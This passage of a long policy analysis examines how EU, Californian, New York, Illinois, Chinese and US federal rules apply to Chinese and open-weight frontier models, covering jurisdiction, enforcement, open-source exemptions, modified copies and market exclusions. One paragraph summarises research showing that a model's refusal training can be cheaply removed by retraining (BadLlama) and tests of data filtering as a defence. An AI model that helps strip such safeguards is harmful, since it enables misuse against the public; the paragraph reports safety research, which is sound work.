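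A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it makes its model available. According to Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documents available for ten years, and answers the authorities' requests. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why. This gives the Commission someone in Europe to question, but the representative doesn't control the model.

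The Act exempts open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. Kimi K3 therefore probably needs a representative. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, may not need one if its licence counts as free and open-source and later training hasn't taken it over the threshold.

### Whether an American court could hear the case

Once a Chinese model passes 10^26 FLOP, a state that wants to penalize its developer will need a court with power over the company, known as personal jurisdiction. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that power. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has asked whether an out-of-state defendant has enough contact with the state to make a lawsuit there fair. In later cases, the Court has asked whether the defendant deliberately did business in the state and whether the claim is connected to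 that business.

A developer that sells subscriptions to Californians and bills them for using its models would probably meet this test. Chinese developers have a large American audience. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that, every week from February 2026, Chinese models accounted for at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter, a platform through which programmers can reach hundreds of models. But American companies may host some of those models, in which case the Chinese developer may have sold nothing to anyone in the United States.

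A laboratory that only posts its weights on a public website would have a better defence. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British manufacturer. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting New Jersey in particular. A laboratory could similarly argue that it does not target any state by posting files for the whole world. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states took a broader view of online business and let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over data it had collected from his phone. But Shopify was handling a purchase he made there, which is a closer connection to the state than a free download.

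The Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate what happens elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. A state can therefore set conditions on what people sell there, even if distant producers have to change their methods. The ruling would help California defend applying its frontier AI law to a foreign developer that sells a frontier model in the state.

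The pork case gives less support to SB 53's duties on internal use. A Chinese company would have to send California regular summaries of the risks from its own staff's use of a model in Beijing. California courts also presume that a statute applies only within the state unless the Legislature indicates otherwise. SB 53 has no territorial clause, so a court could read it more narrowly than Crowell & Moring does. A foreign company might also point out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with other nations.

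Crowell & Moring's reading is most convincing for a developer that is above the threshold and sells directly to customers in the three states. If a laboratory only publishes model weights, a state would face a serious dispute over jurisdiction before it could address safety.

### What a regulator could do to a company with no local assets

California's Attorney General could sue a Chinese laboratory that had $600 million in annual revenue, trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, sold access to it in California and never published a framework. The Attorney General would probably have to send the court papers through the Chinese government under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal documents abroad. If the laboratory ignored the case, the court could still order it to pay up to $1 million per violation.

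Collecting the money would be the hard part, because courts generally refuse to enforce penalties owed to a foreign government. A California judgment would therefore be of little use in China. The state would have to look for assets in the United States, and it might find some. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, offers its models through American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. If Amazon owed a developer money, a court could in principle order Amazon to pay the state instead. The state could collect much less from a developer that served customers only from its own computers abroad.

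SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to ban a model or to order a cloud company to stop hosting it. New York's law goes a little further by barring large developers that haven't registered from deploying frontier models in the state. But the daily fine for not registering adds up to only $365,000 a year. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily pay that, and one with no American assets could refuse to pay.

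The Commission has stronger powers, but it too would struggle to collect a fine in China, so the threat of a fine depends on how much business a company has in Europe. Xiaomi sells phones across the EU, and Alibaba owns the shopping site AliExpress. Alibaba has European sales and property to protect, and its worldwide turnover exceeds $100 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be more than $3 billion. DeepSeek and Moonshot are mainly AI laboratories and have far less business in Europe.

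The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market. Friedl notes that it can do so for something as basic as failing to appoint a representative. A restriction would matter to a company that wanted European customers but could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

Regulators may get faster results from the companies that distribute or host a foreign developer's apps and models. Apple, Google and the large cloud providers have offices, staff and revenue in Europe, and would rather drop one app or model than lose a dispute with a regulator. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

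### Italy's order against DeepSeek

A similar dispute had already arisen in Italy in late January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot topped app download charts. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day earlier.

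Removing DeepSeek from app stores in Italy made it harder to get but did not cut off access completely, because removal doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it or block the developer's website. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case, alleging that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority would have had little reason to do so if Italians could no longer use the service.

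The companies took part in the competition case, which the authority closed in January 2026 after accepting their commitments to give clearer warnings. Within about a year of denying that they were subject to European law, they were making binding promises to an Italian regulator. They may have decided that access to European users was worth some compliance, though clearer warnings are a small concession.

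The case is only a partial guide to enforcing frontier AI laws. The Garante acted under the EU's data protection law, and its order did not depend on what DeepSeek's model could do. An order about personal data also works best against a chatbot, because each message goes to the developer's servers. An Italian company that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own machines would have sent DeepSeek no data, so the order would not have affected it.

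### Which Chinese developers have signed the EU's Code

The five leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi, had not signed the EU's Code of Practice by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The page lists none of the five, though the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

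The Code is voluntary, so their absence from it doesn't prove that they are breaking the law. Meta hasn't signed it either. But critics can compare a signatory's conduct with the Code's specific public commitments, while they can judge a company that hasn't signed only against the more general wording of the Act.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company has appointed an authorised representative. The mandate is a written agreement between the provider and the representative, who must show it to the authorities on request. Friedl mentions no duty to publish it. A critic could ask the company, but it wouldn't have to answer.

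The state laws do not currently seem to require any of these companies to publish a frontier AI framework. However, Z.ai voluntarily promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reports that Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Another Chinese developer, 01.AI, had joined by February 2025. No regulator enforces the commitments, but critics can ask both companies whether they have kept their promise.

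### China's own rules

Chinese developers do face regulation at home. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file information about the algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require output to reflect "core socialist values". These rules are stricter than the American ones in that officials can keep a service off the market. But much of their purpose is to control content, and they don't cover services that Chinese companies offer only abroad.

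In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed rules that look more like frontier AI laws. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. They would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

ChinaTalk describes a licence requirement for the weights, source code and training methods of large models. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for performance, usage or one of several other measures. The Straits Times describes a narrower requirement, which would apply only if the model had also been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or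 public safety if leaked.

The table compares these tests with the American and European thresholds, using ChinaTalk's version of the draft.

| Model | Total parameters | SB 53: above 10^26 FLOP | EU systemic risk: above 10^25 FLOP | Chinese export draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Probably below | Probably above | Meets the size test |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Probably below | Probably above | Meets the size test |
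| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Below | Close to the threshold | Below the size test; could qualify by ranking |

The size test covers models that a compute threshold misses. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often use the mixture-of-experts design, which gives a model many parameters relative to its training compute. A developer could avoid the size test by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, but it might still qualify by its ranking.

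The exemptions in China's draft export controls would leave much of the risk to other countries in place. Technology that is already public would not need a licence, so the published weights of K3 would stay available. The government also proposes automatic licences for some open-source exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use covered models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without restriction. According to The Straits Times, deploying a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese provider that owned the servers might get a licence automatically.

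The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson defended the draft on safety grounds, citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while others in the package, such as those on training data and cyber capabilities, mainly protect the state. ChinaTalk's explanation fits the exemptions better, because a developer could offer a dangerous model worldwide through its website without a licence but would need one to sell the source code to a foreign partner. None of these accounts describes a duty to test models for dangerous abilities or publish the results.

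The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but part of the scheme took effect immediately, on 16 October. A Chinese company that sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner, must now register the transfer first. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases. The government could use the completed forms to learn which models leave the country and how, but the public would not necessarily see the forms.

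### American sanctions and chip controls

The US government has threatened Moonshot with much harsher penalties than any in the state laws, but its complaint is about alleged copying and the use of restricted chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of imposing financial sanctions on Moonshot or adding it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology.

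Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. Anthropic said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, some of them through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this months before K3 came out, so it supports the claim that Moonshot has copied from Claude but doesn't show how much K3 gained. China's Commerce Ministry called the American threats baseless and promised countermeasures.

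Sanctions would hurt Moonshot far more than a $1 million fine. The company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Being put on the Entity List could cut it off from American chips, software and cloud services. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that US officials believe distillation helps China develop AI that could threaten American national security. But even if the United States imposed every penalty it has threatened, Moonshot would not have to assess K3's catastrophic risks or report an incident. The grounds for these penalties also would not apply to a company that built an equally dangerous model with its own methods and legally bought chips.

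A new American chip rule has a similar purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around limits on buying chips by using data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to protect national security. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

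According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This official measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit applies worldwide, and data centres that share work count as one. It can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a company on that scale.

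Twelve million units is roughly the performance of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. If each chip could do a million billion operations a second and ran at 40% efficiency, as in the earlier cost estimate, 760 of them would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese laboratory could still use chips in China or rent from several unconnected data centres, but the rule could affect much of its supply. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

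If the American chip export rule works, Chinese laboratories will train with less compute and rely more on efficient methods, so their models may stay below 10^26 FLOP even as they improve. The rule would then help keep these developers outside America's own frontier AI laws on catastrophic risk.

The US government may go further and restrict the models themselves. US policymakers have discussed banning Chinese open-weight models, and Singh reports that Chinese developers worry about such a ban. It could bind American cloud companies and businesses even if the developer ignored it. Its effect on safety would depend on why officials imposed it and whether a developer could get it lifted by testing its models and fixing the problems.

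The US government tests some Chinese models itself. National Law Review reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. It found V4-Pro roughly eight months behind the American frontier and GLM-5.2 roughly six. Because both models have public weights, outside testers can run them without the developers' permission. Testers can learn a good deal about what the models can do, but not whether DeepSeek or Z.ai looked for dangerous abilities before release, or what either company would do if it found one.

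## Open-weight releases

SB 53 applies to open-weight models. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights for anyone to download meets that definition, so a developer that releases a new frontier model this way must publish a transparency report by the time it posts the weights, just as it would if it were selling access.

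New York and Illinois have no exemption for open-weight releases either. The New York State Senate's amending bill repeats California's definition of "deploy", and the Illinois General Assembly's text, in the version the state Senate passed, nearly matches it. Under all three laws, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, and Illinois adds "researching" to that list. A developer might post weights in Illinois under a research-only licence and claim that it had not deployed the model. The claim would be weak for a public download, because the developer couldn't tell what most people wanted the files for. New York's exemption for academic research, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, depends on who does the work, not on whether they publish the weights.

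The reporting duty may still miss some open releases because it applies only to new or substantially modified models. For example, a company might sell access to a model for a year and then publish the weights unchanged. It could argue that the model is not new and needs no second report, even though the company can no longer control it.

Another clause makes it harder to justify a release by pointing to earlier ones. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount instructions for making a weapon in its model's output if a textbook contains them, but not if the only other source is a rival's open-weight model. New York and Illinois have the same clause.

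### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU does have an exemption, which may explain the mistaken belief about California. Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, or, if they are outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Someone who downloads a model can inspect its weights but can't tell from them whose books or photographs the developer used.

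To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the provider also may not charge for any of this. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences fail because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A licence can still require credit to the developer and include proportionate safety restrictions.

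The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence allows. The Act's preamble states that openness alone does not justify excusing such models from the Act's duties, and that providers may find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open release. Under the Act, openness can therefore replace some paperwork, but not testing a model or reducing its risks.

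An open release can also reduce other companies' duties. The Code of Practice exempts a provider from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Each more capable open release therefore extends the exemption to the closed models it surpasses.

### How the tests apply to DeepSeek V4-Pro

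As DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows, the state laws' treatment of open weights matters little today, but the EU's treatment can matter a lot. The table applies the legal tests in order, using the earlier compute estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Pro came out in 2026, so it doesn't get the extra time the EU gives models that were already on the market in August 2025.

| Test | Answer for V4-Pro | Consequence |
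|---|---|---|
| Did training take more than 10^26 FLOP? | No, less than a tenth of that | No state duties, open or closed |
| Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market? | Almost certainly, since the EU counts a public download as placing a model on the market | The EU's basic duties apply unless the exemption lifts them |
| Did training take more than 10^25 FLOP? | Uncertain, and later training could have taken it over | If yes, the heaviest duties apply and the exemption is lost |
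| If not, is the licence free and open-source? | Yes, if it matches the MIT licence DeepSeek used for R1 | Only the copyright policy and training summary remain |

DeepSeek's EU duties could therefore range from producing two documents to testing, mitigating risks and reporting incidents, depending on a token count that only DeepSeek knows. The Commission could also end the exemption by designating V4-Pro as a systemic-risk model.

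### What a developer can do after release

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, block a customer, add a filter or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can do these things only on its own service. Khawam (2026) describes this as a loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If a developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them delete the old one.

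The state laws' incident rules work less well for open-weight models, because a developer can report only what it knows about. If a criminal runs a copy on a rented server, the developer may never learn of the incident. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may help when a victim or security researcher knows which model was involved. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

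Few incidents involving open-weight models count as theft of the weights or tampering with them, because little access is unauthorized when the developer has invited everyone to download and modify the weights. The most severe harms would still count as catastrophic risks that had come true, even if they involved a copy running on someone else's servers.

A large developer has to do its most useful safety work on an open-weight model before release. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy. For an open release, a good framework would also disclose whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards removed, though SB 53 doesn't specifically require that.

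### Who answers for a modified copy

Modified copies of open-weight models are common. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). K2.5 is far below the state threshold, so neither company has state duties because of it. But the same arrangement with a larger base model would raise two questions that SB 53 leaves partly open.

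One question about open-weight releases is whether the original developer has to report on other people's changes. Chilson, writing in Out of Control before the bill passed, noted that it required a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" but didn't specify who had to have made the changes. With an open-weight model, that person might be anonymous. He proposed adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties, but the enacted text doesn't include it. The text still suggests that the original developer doesn't have to report such changes, because it requires a developer to publish the report before or while "deploying" the modified version, and a developer doesn't deploy a version that a stranger made and released.

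The harder question is whether a developer that modifies an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a medical software start-up fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much. If only the start-up's own compute counts, as Chilson argues, it has no duties. If the original compute counts too, the start-up becomes a frontier developer and has to report incidents and publish a transparency report.

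Commentators disagree about whether companies that adapt open-weight models count as frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies which only use, host, license or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's definition, which matches California's. But the firm's list doesn't mention retraining a model's weights, which goes further than building an application. In Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, about the Illinois bill, a commentator named Kudon says that smaller companies adapting open-source models with "the same compute" typically "fall into that definition".

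Illinois's wording supports Kudon's view slightly more than California's does. The version the state Senate passed defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. That definition counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and the Illinois text omits California's reference to the computing power the person has used. A court could still read it as requiring the person's own training to pass 10^26 FLOP, which is the more natural meaning. But a company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model has slightly more reason to seek legal advice about Illinois's rules than about California's.

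Chilson's reading avoids burdening thousands of small modifiers, but it could leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. One company could train an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another could train it further with the same amount. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would make the result a frontier model if the original run counts. But neither company would have used more than 10^26 FLOP, so nobody would have to publish a report on the model.

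Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it can add to the existing documentation instead of rewriting it. But if the original model has systemic risk, a developer that exceeds the threshold must also meet the heaviest duties and notify the Commission.

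Few companies that modify an open-weight model will come close to using a third of its original training compute. For V4-Pro, a third of the estimated compute is about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on more than 10 trillion extra tokens. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of that amount.

When someone modifying a model can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The lower threshold could cover much smaller modifications. A company training a model of V4-Pro's size would reach it after about 110 billion tokens. A developer that kept its compute secret could therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise have avoided.

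The one-third rule is clear and easy to apply, but it measures the compute used for a modification, not the danger the modification adds. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of its original compute without becoming a provider under the guidelines, but a company that spends months training the model in Finnish might become one.

### Companies that only host a model

A cloud company that runs an unmodified open-weight model for customers "deploys" it under the state laws' definition, because it makes the model available to them. But only frontier developers must publish a transparency report, and hosting a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer. A host that isn't a large frontier developer probably doesn't risk Illinois's daily fine for missing registration either. The fine applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current filing,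 which seems broad enough to include hosts, but the same section requires only large frontier developers to file.

The law is less clear when the host has trained its own frontier model. Suppose Google were a large frontier developer and offered another laboratory's new open-weight frontier model through its cloud service. SB 53 requires a report when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", and that clause isn't limited to the developer's own models. Read literally, it would require Google to report on a model it didn't train. The wider context suggests that Google wouldn't have to, because the report must summarize assessments made under the developer's own framework, which covers that developer's frontier models.

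Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model in a public repository is the company that uploaded it, not the repository's operator. An operator that builds a chatbot or another product around the model may have duties under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, but it doesn't take over the model developer's duties.

These rules spare hosts from answering for design choices they didn't make, but they also leave out the companies best placed to notice misuse after an open release. A host can see how much a customer uses a model, may be able to inspect requests, and can cut the customer off. The developer can't do any of this when the model runs on someone else's servers. A frontier law could require hosts of the largest open-weight models to report serious misuse without making them responsible for testing, but none of the four does.

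### The White House's testing framework

The federal government has gone further than the states by making an exception for open-weight models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the framework finished on 3 August without publishing the document, its tests or a starting date. Officials explained it to leading AI companies at a private meeting the next day.

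Press accounts agree that open models are exempt, but they describe the exemption differently:

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, says that it covers open models made by American companies. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also describes an exemption for American companies' models.
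- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, says officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing either.
- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, refer to open models without giving a nationality in their headline.

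The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg may be describing different parts of the same exclusion, though their headlines seem to conflict. If the framework asks only for closed American models, as Ramkumar reports, it leaves out every Chinese model, open or closed. Nobody outside the meeting can confirm this while the text remains private. According to udn's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, a Taiwanese news report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this secrecy, saying that sharing the framework with only a few companies raised doubts about how the government judges the safety of advanced models.

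Participation is voluntary, which limits the exemption's effect. But Ramkumar reports that executives consider skipping the tests risky, especially if a safety problem emerges later. Exempt developers don't face that pressure. The framework may also miss some closed models, since the companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. People familiar with the plan expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

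The exemption seems to have stayed in place through the autumn. On 29 September, six companies, including Nvidia and Meta, which both publish open-weight models, signed a White House accord that calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes the accord as voluntary and apparently without legal force, and mentions no change to the testing framework. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over alleged distillation.

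In November, officials were considering a rule for US companies that use Chinese AI models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, reports that companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose this use on their websites. The rule might embarrass some companies into switching models, but the public would not learn from it whether anyone had tested the Chinese models for dangerous abilities.

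### The argument over exempting open models

Supporters of an exemption first point to outside scrutiny, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's tests of V4-Pro. Academics can also examine an open-weight model's internal workings, which companies that sell access usually keep hidden. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness helps strengthen AI security.

The evidence on competition is stronger. Uren describes a November 2026 congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, open-weight models accounted for 60% of American usage in August, and most of them were Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its figures may overstate open models' share of the whole market because it attracts customers who like to switch models. The figures could also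 understate that share because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, closes or falls out with the government, though it still needs someone to build new models. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility", and it told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. But the congressional report raises the concern that American firms are exchanging dependence on a few American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make it harder for a government to control access to information.

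Critics of an exemption emphasise that nobody can undo an open release. Ramkumar mentions that Anthropic had two versions of its Mythos model shut down earlier in 2026. Nobody could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already copied. An error in a developer's risk assessment is therefore much more serious when the weights are public, even if the model is no more capable than a closed one.

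Safeguards are also easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B to answer harmful requests it had been trained to refuse, with little loss of general ability. That model is old and weak by current standards, but anyone who holds a newer model's weights can still retrain it. A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. It is unclear whether filtering would work as well for a model hundreds of times larger.

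Developers can test for this problem before they publish. In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This result partly supports both sides, since it suggests that an open release can add little danger and shows that a developer can check this beforehand.

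The benefits of open models are good reasons not to ban them or require monitoring that their developers can't carry out, but much weaker reasons to exempt them from testing before release. Testing would delay a release by only a few weeks, and customers would still get a cheap model they could run themselves. A small laboratory might struggle to pay for the tests, but the government could limit them to the most capable models or carry them out itself. The developer of a closed model can still restrict it if tests find a problem after release, but an open-weight developer can't withdraw its model, so it has to find problems before release. The White House framework asks for early tests from developers of closed models but exempts open-weight developers.

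## Models withheld from a market or never released

A developer can also avoid some of these laws by not offering its model in the places they cover, or by not releasing it at all. The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, so they don't apply to a company that keeps its model off that market. California's law is harder to avoid this way because it depends mostly on who trained the model.

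### What counts as entering the EU market

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model on the EU market for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as offering Europeans access through a programming interface or cloud service, posting the weights for them to download, copying the model onto a customer's machines, or putting it inside a chatbot or phone app. Every example in the final guidelines mentions the European market, so releasing a model only in Brazil doesn't count. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the draft didn't mention that market in every example.

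A developer that stays out of Europe can still be responsible for its model there if a customer sells a product containing it. Suppose an American laboratory supplies a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. By default, the American laboratory is its provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The Canadian company becomes the provider only if the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products.

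The Canadian company would have to document how another company trained the model and publish a summary of training data it had probably never seen. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Canadian company would also have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission's rule ensures that some company always has these duties, but that company may struggle to carry them out, so a cautious one would choose a different model.

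Developers that exclude Europe from an open-weight release also risk losing the Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, a developer must let anyone interested obtain the model. It may check users for safety reasons, but the checks must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that shuts out Europeans would almost certainly fail this test. If the exclusion then proved legally ineffective, the developer would be the provider of a model on the EU market, without the exemption.

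The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a different reading risks a dispute.

### Meta's and Tencent's exclusions

In July 2024, Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, but would not offer it in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Meta's problem was with privacy law rather than the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent EU users more than two billion notices explaining how to opt out. In June it received an order to pause. It still planned to launch the model in the UK, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it was less uncertain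 about how British regulators would apply that law.

Meta kept the restriction for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested that the AI Act's transparency requirements were the reason. The evidence for that is weak, because Meta still offered Europeans its text-only models, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models don't depend on whether a model can process images. Privacy law doesn't fully explain the distinction either, since people's posts contain text as well as pictures.

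Meta's Llama 4 policy denies rights to the multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but not to people who use a finished product containing the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a company based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and have staff in its EU office work on them. A company in Boston can therefore build on the models and sell the result in Lyon, though a start-up in Lyon can't build on them.

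Because Meta allows these sales, it probably hasn't excluded the EU clearly enough to satisfy the Commission. Once the Boston company's product went on sale in Lyon, Meta would be the provider of the model inside it. Meta wrote the restriction before the Commission published its guidelines, and models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. From then on, Meta could have the same duties as if it had released the models in the EU itself.

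Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, wrote a much stricter exclusion. The licence for its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model, released in September 2025, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Users may not distribute the model or use its output in those places. A designer in Tokyo, for example, would breach the licence by using a picture generated with the model in an advertisement in Paris. Tencent had put the same exclusion in its licence for a 3D model in January 2025.

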